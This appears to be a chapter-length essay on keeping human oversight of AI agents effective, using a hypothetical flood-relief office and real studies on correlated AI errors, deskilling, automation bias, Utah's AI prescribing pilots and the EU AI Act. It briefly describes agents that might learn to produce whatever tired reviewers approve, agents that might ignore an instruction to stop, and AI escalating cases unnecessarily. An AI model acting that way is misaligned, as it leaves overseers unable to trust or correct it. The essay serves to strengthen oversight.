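When GPT reviewed Claude's programs, the final version was right on three problems that Claude alone had failed and wrong on 13 that Claude alone had solved. These models are no longer the newest, so their ranking is of little use now. The 13 new failures are still a reason to let an AI reviewer raise objections but not change a decision by itself.

#### Errors that both agents share

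Even models from different companies make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, including those from different companies. An AI judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it shared them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

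Better models might still make human review unnecessary in some fields. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents already supersede human inspection of code. But it concedes that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code if both come from the same model family, and that an AI may silently approve a change that a human reviewer would admit to being unsure about.

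Missing local knowledge is a different problem from lack of ability. Suppose the agents make 20 errors, of which 15 are ordinary slips and five are caused by facts that nobody has recorded, such as the drain. An AI reviewer that reads the same files might catch 12 of the slips and none of the other five. That would cut the total by more than half, but five of the eight remaining errors would be ones that only a caseworker would recognise.

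An AI reviewer can do better if it has information that the first agent didn't use. In the failed runs described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two kinds of control could have caught most of the errors: an independent judge and a fresh check of the environment, such as reopening a file to see whether it contains what the agent reported. The paper also cites earlier findings that a checker with the same information as the first agent adds little.

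The office could therefore give the AI reviewer the claim and the original documents, but not the first agent's explanation, and have it check the property register and the neighbours' claims again. Ordinary software can find omissions by comparing each file with a list of required documents. Random audits should come after the AI review, so that they measure the errors that would reach families. The audits must include claims on which both AIs agreed, because a wrong decision about the drain would probably be among them.

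## Keeping specialists fit to supervise

The calculations so far assume that a caseworker who catches 70% of errors this month will still catch 70% next year. Supervising agents may lower that figure. She gets tired over the course of a day. Over weeks, if the agents rarely fail, her attention slips and she loses track of what is happening in her district. Over months, she may lose skills (known as deskilling) because the agents now do the work that used to exercise them.

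### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where a machine did the routine work and a person watched, ready to take over. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator the rest. As the machines improved, operators had to act less often, so they got less practice. But when they did have to act, something had already gone wrong, and this took more skill than ordinary work.

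Bainbridge gave several reasons why the operator would be unprepared. People recall most easily what they use often, and they develop working knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone who takes over suddenly can't do. Even a motivated person can't keep watching a screen for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

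In the flood-relief office, the agents handle the ordinary claims and leave the caseworker the refusals and the disputes over walls. But she learned what flood damage in her district normally looks like by working on ordinary claims.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, and its control rooms differ from a claims office. A caseworker, unlike a pilot, can usually put a claim aside and read up on it. The half-hour limit is also less firm than it sounds. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that attention doesn't always decline with time and that much depends on how demanding the task is.

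### Tiredness within a day

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that workers whose AI use needed a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity with four or more.

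These are self-reports and correlations. People with heavy workloads may both use more tools and feel more tired. The question asked whether such fatigue had ever happened, so 14% isn't the share of people who feel it on an ordinary day. The peak at three tools is also weak evidence of how many agents one person can supervise. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* reports that AI can help workers avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks. An agent would probably relieve a caseworker's strain by filling in her forms, but probably not by giving her 20 more judgements to check.

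Breaks make people feel less tired, but it is less clear that they improve accuracy. A study in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023) followed 45 British breast screeners who each read 40 scans, taking about 106 minutes on average. The 21 who had a break rated their fatigue at 33% afterwards, compared with 44% for the others. But *Take a break*, the full report, found no significant effect on accuracy. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined more than 170,000 routine cases read by seven people. Readers called women back for further tests 2.3% more often in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The extra recalls could have been cancers or false alarms, so it is unclear whether accuracy changed.

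Each caseworker has about 21 checks a day. The office could split them into four blocks of a little over an hour, with visits and calls in between. This takes almost no extra time because the visits and calls have to happen anyway. The block length is a guess, and the office can adjust it by comparing how many planted errors caseworkers catch early and late in a block.

### Attention over weeks

Cars offer some of the best evidence on how people get used to a machine that usually works. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, lent drivers a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls the speed and keeps the car in its lane while the driver stays responsible. The institute's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were at first about as attentive with the system as without it. After a month of using it, they were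 more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning.

A later trial had 29 drivers in three groups. According to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, the first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third, whose cars had better attention reminders, stayed about the same. The reminders may explain the difference, but so may a change in recruitment. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that after the second group, the researchers took only people who drove a lot on highways.

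A caseworker whose agents have been right for six weeks will probably relax, and telling her to stay alert is unlikely to help much. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking the supervisor a question at important moments, such as what evidence would change her mind about a claim. They argue for this but don't test it on people who supervise agents. Still, she would at least have to think about the claim to answer.

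She also needs to know what else is happening in her district. She sees about 21 of the roughly 100 claims it produces each day, and more than half of those reach her because something looked odd, so she could easily miss that a whole street has started using the same builder. The nine or so random audits among her checks give her a fairer picture of the district's claims, which is another reason not to drop them on busy days. After a holiday, she could copy Bainbridge's operators and spend the first quarter of an hour reading recent ordinary claims.

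Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, either between tasks or between versions of the same task with and without AI. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* offers general support, noting that breaks from the main task ease the decline in attention. The office should rotate its caseworkers between kinds of work rather than between districts, because a caseworker who changed districts every month would stay fresh but never learn about the drain.

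### The colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots during the examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors then did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

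The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are harder to exclude, because the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. The patients differed between the periods. For example, the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, though that should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only for those they had recorded. They did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and hurried examinations over a busy winter could lower the detection rate just as lost skill would.

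*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. This argument is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which matches the main result and may have missed significance because the study was small. But the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063).

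Budzyń and his co-author Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they said pointed to a real change in behaviour. But the average doctor contributed only about 42 examinations before and 34 after, too few to judge individuals. Replying to letters from other doctors, they and a colleague described the work as hypothesis-generating.

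#### What happened in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is a rougher measure than counting those that found adenomas.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
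|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. The less experienced doctors appear to have kept some of their gain, but the remaining gain disappears when the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the examinations, since some did only a few in the last phase. The result for the experienced doctors does not rule out a modest loss.

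The two studies may both be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when tested, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. An earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is on would fit this, because a habit of waiting for prompts is easier to reverse than a lost skill. That is only partly reassuring for the relief office, which doesn't plan to remove its agents. Like the Polish doctors, a caseworker who handles one claim alone still uses AI for the rest of the day, reading agents' proposals.

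In one of the letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole surface of the bowel, and this shift is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. This distinction helps in deciding which skills to protect. It matters little if a caseworker gets slower at adding up receipts, but she needs to keep her ability to notice a tide mark because that is part of what the office employs her for.

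### Experts who follow wrong advice

A specialist who keeps her skill can still fail to use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

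Real systems make far fewer mistakes than that, and no patient depended on the ratings, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Experience clearly helped, but it was far from full protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern among tutors. When an AI labelled a tutoring decision wrongly, tutors got it wrong 66% of the time, compared with 76% for lay people.

An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead specialists. Sánchez cites a study of ten breast-screening readers who normally found 71% of a set of cancers, but found 39% when they worked with an AI that had failed to flag those cancers. This is closer to the relief office's problem with the drain, where the agents raise no doubt.

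Training alone may not solve this. In another trial in the same review, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. General distrust isn't a good remedy either. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that experts tend to discount even advice that is better than their own judgement. The physicians who made AMIE's diagnoses worse may have done the same.

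#### Forming a view first

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's, so that the agent's view doesn't anchor their own. A randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* gives this recommendation little support. Clinicians who diagnosed cases with conventional resources scored 75%. Those who got the AI's opinion after forming their own scored 82%, and those who got it first scored 85%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

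The AI alone scored 87%, so relying on it early was a good strategy. The trial can't show what happens when the person knows something important that the AI doesn't. The relief office should therefore keep this remedy for claims that depend on local knowledge. On the 16 claims a day that match a caseworker's warning signs, she could look at the photographs and write down "flood" or "drain", with a reason, before opening the agent's proposal. At two minutes each, this would take the time of fewer than three checks a day. When the task is adding up receipts, she may as well see the agent's answer first.

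### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate to agents look for and weigh evidence less often, so their judgement weakens. They then approve explanations because the wording is fluent. If developers treat these approvals as signs of success when training the next agents, those agents learn to produce whatever tired people approve. The paper presents this last step as a potential loop, not an observed one.

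They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often over many steps. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

Some experiments support the claim. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading. Participants given AI help did better while they had it, but once it was removed, they did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

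But AI can also teach. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment in which high-school pupils who had used unrestricted AI later did worse at mathematics without it, while an AI tutor designed to guide pupils largely avoided this harm. Another study it cites found no later loss of skill. The customer-support workers described earlier kept some of their gains when their assistant stopped working. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better-quality colonoscopies, but the study had only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

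Whether oversight degrades the overseer's skills therefore seems to depend largely on whether the person still does the thinking. Most of these experiments tested people who used AI for help with their own task, often briefly, rather than experts who had supervised agents for a year. An office can't use them to predict whether its caseworkers will lose skill, or how fast, but it can take precautions that are easy enough to be worthwhile either way.

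### Practice without agents

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly each shift. Mitchell and colleagues want supervisors to do their underlying task regularly without AI, and van de Sande and colleagues want scheduled periods with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. None of them reports a trial showing that such practice preserves skill. The reasons for it are the general finding that unused skills fade and the fact that an office can measure specialists' skills when they work unaided.

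Suppose each caseworker handles one claim from start to finish every other day, which takes her 30 minutes. Across the office, that takes an hour a day, the same time as five of the 84 checks. Software should choose the claims at random so that she gets ordinary ones too. An agent can prepare the same claim without her seeing its answer, and if the two answers differ, a colleague decides which is right.

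The office shouldn't expect quick proof from this. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% correct, it would need about 200 unaided claims before the fall and 200 after. At two a day, each set would take about five months. For a single caseworker, it would take well over a year and a half. The office would have had the problem for a while before it could demonstrate deskilling, so it should start the practice without waiting for evidence.

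Rare events need a different kind of practice. The caseworkers could switch off the agents for a morning and work through old claims from the last severe flood, which would also show whether the office could cope with an outage. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so such exercises should teach people how to investigate, not only what to do in a few rehearsed situations.

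None of this will last if managers judge caseworkers by the number of claims they clear. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and rewarding careful oversight. They also suggest tracking signs of fatigue, such as shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to rate staff. If the office collects this data, it should promise to use it only to schedule breaks and reduce workloads, and keep that promise.

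### Training the next specialists

Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The relief office may be in the same position. Its caseworkers started out by checking whether claims were complete and whether addresses were in the flooded area. Agents now do both checks alone, so a recruit would start with disputed claims without first having seen a few hundred undisputed ones.

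Beginners who use AI for their work can end up less able to supervise it later. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, which is most of what a supervisor of coding agents does. The effect was strongest in those who used the AI passively. Access to AI did not make the engineers significantly faster. Good results with AI also don't prove that a beginner is learning. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI but had no lasting gain from it.

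Specialists may keep their skills better if they attempt a task before getting AI help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed. The help may not have caused this, since weaker solvers may have asked for it more often. People also asked more when help was cheaper. The paper suggests encouraging a first attempt, delaying help or giving only hints.

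The relief office could employ a trainee to work through eight ordinary claims a day by hand. She would see the agent's proposal only after making her own decision, and would have to explain any difference between the two. If a caseworker spent five minutes with her on each claim, this would take 40 minutes of the caseworker's day, the time needed for just over three checks. In a year of 220 working days, the trainee would handle 1,760 claims. A manual and a week's course are no substitute for this practice, because Bainbridge thought people taught only in a classroom would neither understand well nor remember what they had learned.

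The main difficulty is timing. The office pays for the trainee this year and benefits later, when a caseworker retires. Agents keep the claims moving in the meantime, so a manager could put off hiring for years without any visible effect.

### Keeping people's trust

A specialist can also lose touch with the families who trusted her. Practice on old claims won't prevent this, because their trust depends on how she treats them.

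Agents can weaken these relationships even when they make no mistakes. If they write the letters and answer routine questions, most families in a district never speak to the caseworker. Those who do hear from her mostly have a disputed claim or a refusal. After a year, families expect trouble when she calls, and they tell her less. She then loses the source of much of her local knowledge, such as which families have moved in together or whose cellar was damp before the flood.

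The college advisers and the Afghan village teams both depended on people's willingness to talk to them, but neither case shows how much contact is enough. The office could start by having each caseworker call or visit one family a day whose claim is going well. At ten minutes a call, this fits into the two hours already set aside for such work, and each caseworker would reach about 20 families a month. She should also deliver good news herself when she can. Agents can summarise the file for her before the call, but they shouldn't sign her name to letters she hasn't read, because a family who mentions one and finds that she knows nothing about it may wonder what else she hasn't read.

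The office can watch for a decline by counting how many new notes in its records come from conversations rather than documents. If a caseworker added 15 such notes in January and two in June, she has probably stopped seeing people, even if her audits look good.

Trust is also the hardest thing to hand to a successor. A trainee can read every note about River Road in an afternoon, but the family agreed to that note because they knew the caseworker who asked. The caseworker should take the trainee on visits for months before leaving, so that the family has met the trainee before the trainee needs to ask them for anything.

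## Widening or withdrawing the agents' authority

Suppose the flood-relief office's audits have looked good for three months, and then a second flood brings in far more claims. A caseworker still has to approve every payment above the normal limit, about ten a day, which takes two hours. A manager wants the agents to make these payments without approval. That may be reasonable, but the office should decide what evidence would justify the change before anyone looks at the results. When many claims are waiting, almost any result can look good enough. In the Afghan village programme, vetting suffered when expansion followed a target and a deadline.

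### Moving up and down by stages

The office can widen the agents' authority for one kind of decision at a time. For large payments, it might define a serious error as paying the wrong household or getting the amount wrong by more than $1,000, and write down these rules:

| Stage | What a caseworker does | Needed to move up | What moves the agents back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves every payment before the bank sends it | 100 payments with no serious error and at most five smaller corrections | |
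| Review | Reviews every payment within a day of its going out | 300 payments with no serious error | One serious error |
| Sampling | Checks three a day, which software picks at random | | One serious error, or six smaller corrections in a month |

At ten payments a day, the agents would need at least eight weeks to reach the sampling stage.

The rules have to set the number of cases to check as well as the standard to meet. Suppose the agents match the caseworkers on 90% of payments and the office wants 95%. The agents have a 39% chance of reaching 95% by luck over 20 payments, but only a 6% chance over 100. A manager who checks the results every day and widens the agents' authority the first time they reach 95% will often give more authority to agents that fall short of the standard.

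Withdrawing the agents' authority should be easier than widening it. Any caseworker could send the agents back a stage on her own, while a promotion could require both the manager and the caseworkers to agree. If she is wrong to send them back, the office loses only a few hours to extra checking.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying staged authority on real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a professional regulator can jointly waive a state rule for one company for a limited time. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne medicine without a doctor writing the prescription. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses one of eight topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

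Accounts of the Utah pilot's stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. The software then prescribes alone, while a physician reviews its decisions daily and later checks only a weekly sample. HealthDay reports that sampling begins at the 500th patient. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary of the signed agreement by the law firm Holland & Knight, says two physicians review each early prescription and the final sample is at least 10%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also specifies two physicians, but lists weekly rather than daily reviews and monthly rather than weekly sampling.

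The software can advance after the 100th patient only if it has agreed with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no "hard stops", which are conditions that rule a patient out, such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18. The state must also approve each advance.

#### What 100 cases can show

The calculation for random audits applies here too. If physicians found no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 4.2% if they noticed only 70% of errors. If they found no errors in 500 prescriptions and missed none, the upper limit would fall to 0.6%.

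The 95% criterion is looser than that, because it allows five disagreements in 100 cases. A system with five disagreements could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%. A good system can also fail the test. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations in earlier cases. If clinicians agreed with exactly 96% of a system's recommendations in the long run, it would fail a 100-case test about one time in five.

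Besides these 100 patients, the evidence includes more than 10,000 cases that the company had already tested, Nolla's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Treating live patients tests things that old cases may not, such as whether people take bad photos of themselves or fail to mention a pregnancy.

The first 100 patients are a much weaker test of the hard stops. If ten of them should be turned away and the software catches all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients. Utah has outside auditors stress-test the safeguards. If the auditors invented 300 patients who should be turned away and the software caught them all, that upper limit would fall to 1%, at least for the kinds of patient the auditors thought of.

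#### Do the steps match the risks?

Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, points out that the most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling. A physician who spots a poor choice of cream a week later can usually change it without lasting harm. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that AI shouldn't practise medicine alone and doubts that it can meet doctors' standards. His doubt matters less for choosing an acne cream than it would for choosing a heart drug, but it matters more for deciding which patients qualify. A pregnant patient who gets the wrong medicine, or a patient whose rash isn't acne, may suffer worse harm than a week on a poorly chosen cream would cause. Physicians could therefore keep confirming that patients qualify after they stop approving the choice of cream.

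How well the last stage catches faults depends heavily on the number of prescriptions. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five have a serious fault. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Weekly sampling at the same rate would have the same chance over the month, but could reveal a fault up to three weeks sooner. If the software issued only 50 prescriptions a month, a physician would check five, and finding no faults in them would still be compatible with an error rate of 45%. Requiring a minimum number of checks would protect patients better than a percentage alone.

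### What to measure

Before it widens the agents' authority, the office needs to know how well the caseworkers do alone, how well the agents do alone, and how well the team does, all on the same kind of claim. Adding a person can make a good system worse, so it can't assume that the team does best. The claims that caseworkers handle unaided for practice already give two of these results, because an agent prepares each one separately. If a second caseworker also reviews the agent's proposal in the usual way, the office has the third. Later evidence or a surveyor can establish the right answer. After 200 claims of each kind, the invented results might be:

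| Kind of claim | Caseworker alone | Agents alone | Agents with caseworker's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing receipts with the price list | 90% right | 97% | 93% |
| Finding the cause of a damp wall | 88% right | 72% | 91% |

The agents should probably get more authority over receipts, but none over damp walls. Reviewing the receipts seems to do more harm than good, though a gap of four points could be partly chance.

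Agents' agreement with human reviewers is quicker to measure than their accuracy, but it has to be compared with how often the humans agree with each other. If two caseworkers agree on only 90% of damp walls, an agent that copied one of them perfectly would fail a test requiring 95% agreement with the other. Utah has an earlier pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other.

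The office should also count unnecessary escalations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations, or about 9% of all cases, unnecessary. Utah's AI office welcomed the caution in a new system, which is sensible while the volume is low, but each unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time.

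The comparison should include delay, because keeping the agents' authority narrow also harms people who have to wait. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* repeats Nolla's figures that patients in Utah wait 61 days on average for a dermatologist and that 11 counties have none. Nolla has a commercial interest in these figures, but for some patients the alternative to the app is clearly no treatment. The state was slower to measure such benefits than to measure safety. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. A relief office could record from the start how many days each family waits for its money, including the tenth who wait longest, whose delays an average would hide.

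The office can check for harm to families' trust, which won't show up as an error, by tracking how many families return a caseworker's call, how many ask for a person instead of an agent, and how many in a small monthly sample say they would tell the office about a change at home. If it widens the agents' authority in only two of the four districts for two months, it can also tell whether trust fell because of the agents or because everyone was tired of the flood.

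### Where averages hide failure

If the agents are right on 98% of claims in three of four equally sized districts and on 86% in the fourth, they average exactly 95% and pass. The weak district is likely to be the one whose drains, builders and family ties nobody has written down, so the average hides failure where a caseworker is most needed. If that district were tested separately on 100 claims, the agents would have less than a 1% chance of passing there.

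Utah changed the Doctronic agreement so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions before that group can advance. Originally, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, most of which might have been for a few common drugs.

Separate tests take longer. With ten large payments a day across the office, each district would need about 40 working days to collect 100, while the whole office would need ten. Some combinations of district and claim type are so rare that they will never reach 100. The agents should stay at the approval stage for those, which takes little of the specialists' time because there are so few claims.

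### When the model changes

The evidence also applies only to the version of the agents that produced it. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after an organisation has accepted it, and the changes receive less scrutiny than the original did. A new version may perform better on average but still misread a form that the old one handled well.

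After the agents are updated, the office's measurements of the caseworkers and its tests of the payment software's hard limits still hold, but it has to measure the agents' own error rate again. It could run both versions on 300 old claims and have caseworkers read only those where the answers differ. Reading 15 such claims would take three hours. This won't reveal errors that both versions make, so the agents should also go back one stage for the next 100 live cases of each kind. A small correction to the wording of letters doesn't need all this, but the office should choose someone other than the supplier to judge what counts as small.

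### Withdrawing authority

A stage is reversible only if the office can stop the agents, repair what they did and carry on without them. The office should work out how to do all three before widening the agents' authority.

A caseworker should be able to stop the agents in one district, or for one kind of decision, without shutting down the office. Software should do this by cutting off the agents' access to payments and letters, because an instruction to stop works only if the agents follow it. Stopping should also leave half-finished work in a safe state. For a flood claim, that means no payment is waiting at the bank, no letter is about to go out, and a note in the file shows where the agent stopped.

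**Undoing.** A fault that ran for five days could have affected 1,760 claims that the agents settled alone. At 84 checks a day, the caseworkers would need 21 working days to recheck them all, or just over two if the files show that only 176 claims relied on the faulty rule. Caseworkers should correct wrong refusals first because those families are still waiting. Overpayments are harder to reverse because a family may have already spent the money, for example on a boiler, so the office should decide in advance when it will absorb the loss.

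**Working by hand.** If a claim takes 30 minutes by hand, four caseworkers who do nothing else can finish 64 a day. Handling all 400 would take 25 people, and the office probably can't keep 21 spare caseworkers. It can decide which claims can't wait, such as emergency living grants. If 50 of these arrive a day, the four could handle them in 25 of their 32 hours, while the other claims queue. The office can also keep a list of people who have worked on claims in the past year, and arrange to borrow staff from a neighbouring office.

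Withdrawing an agent's authority can require far more human review, as Utah's rules for AI prescribing show. A company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, which immediately pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to physician review. If the software issued 2,000 prescriptions a month and one physician sampled 200 of them, going back to having two physicians approve each prescription would raise the number of reviews from 200 to 4,000. The state's published answers don't set a number of physicians that a company must keep in reserve. Without a reserve, returning to full review would in practice mean stopping the service. Most acne patients could wait a few weeks for it to resume, but a pause that long would be unacceptable in work that had left a family without a kitchen.

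### Who answers for decisions nobody examined

Every prescription in the Utah pilots is issued under the name and licence of an overseeing physician. Once physicians check only a tenth, most prescriptions will carry the name of someone who never looked at them. The flood-relief office would have the same problem if it put its caseworkers' names on every decision. Agents settle 352 claims a day on their own and caseworkers audit 36 of those, so each of the four caseworkers would be answerable for 79 decisions a day that she hadn't seen.

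Naming a responsible physician tells patients whom to call, and a physician whose licence is at stake has a reason to refuse a bad system. According to Holland & Knight, Utah's agreements suspend only the state's own enforcement of certain rules and don't shield the company or its clinicians from liability. Companies must have insurance that covers harm from the AI or set aside their own funds. Federal law still applies, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

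#### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Agents that decide who qualifies for essential public assistance would probably fall under the listed uses.

Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in operation. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 14* calls for measures in proportion to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context. In the wording that the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce, the people in charge must be able to:

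- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues.

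#### Too many decisions for one person

Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. A caseworker could have all five abilities but time to use them on only a handful of claims. The duty to remain aware of automation bias looks especially weak, since even trained physicians have followed wrong advice. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. They also point out that many agents won't count as high-risk, so most of the Act's substantive obligations won't apply to them.

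One reply is that a supervisor can be responsible for a system without examining each case. Utah takes this view of prescription renewals, which a physician approves "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set" for the AI. This is fair if the physician sets the protocol, sees the error figures and can stop the software. But if the company sets the protocol and the physician only signs it, she takes the blame for decisions she couldn't influence.

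The law can also hold the organisation responsible. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They worry more about tracing responsibility when agents from several organisations act together. Current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally answerable for the action. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company, with legal limits that software checks before each action. That could make it much easier to find the responsible person, but it wouldn't give that person more time to supervise the agents.

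A regulator could also decide that oversight isn't effective if the overseer has no time for it, and require fewer cases per person. That would be a serious response, but applying the same limit to cases involving acne creams and to refusals of emergency aid would be wasteful.

Without waiting for regulators to agree, the relief office can make each caseworker answerable for the claims she decides or checks and for the instructions she writes. The manager who chose the stage and the number of agents would answer for the claims that nobody examined, and the office would compensate families for mistakes. Each file should record whether a person looked at the claim, and for how long. A letter about a claim that nobody examined should carry the office's name rather than a caseworker's signature, and include a telephone number that reaches a caseworker.
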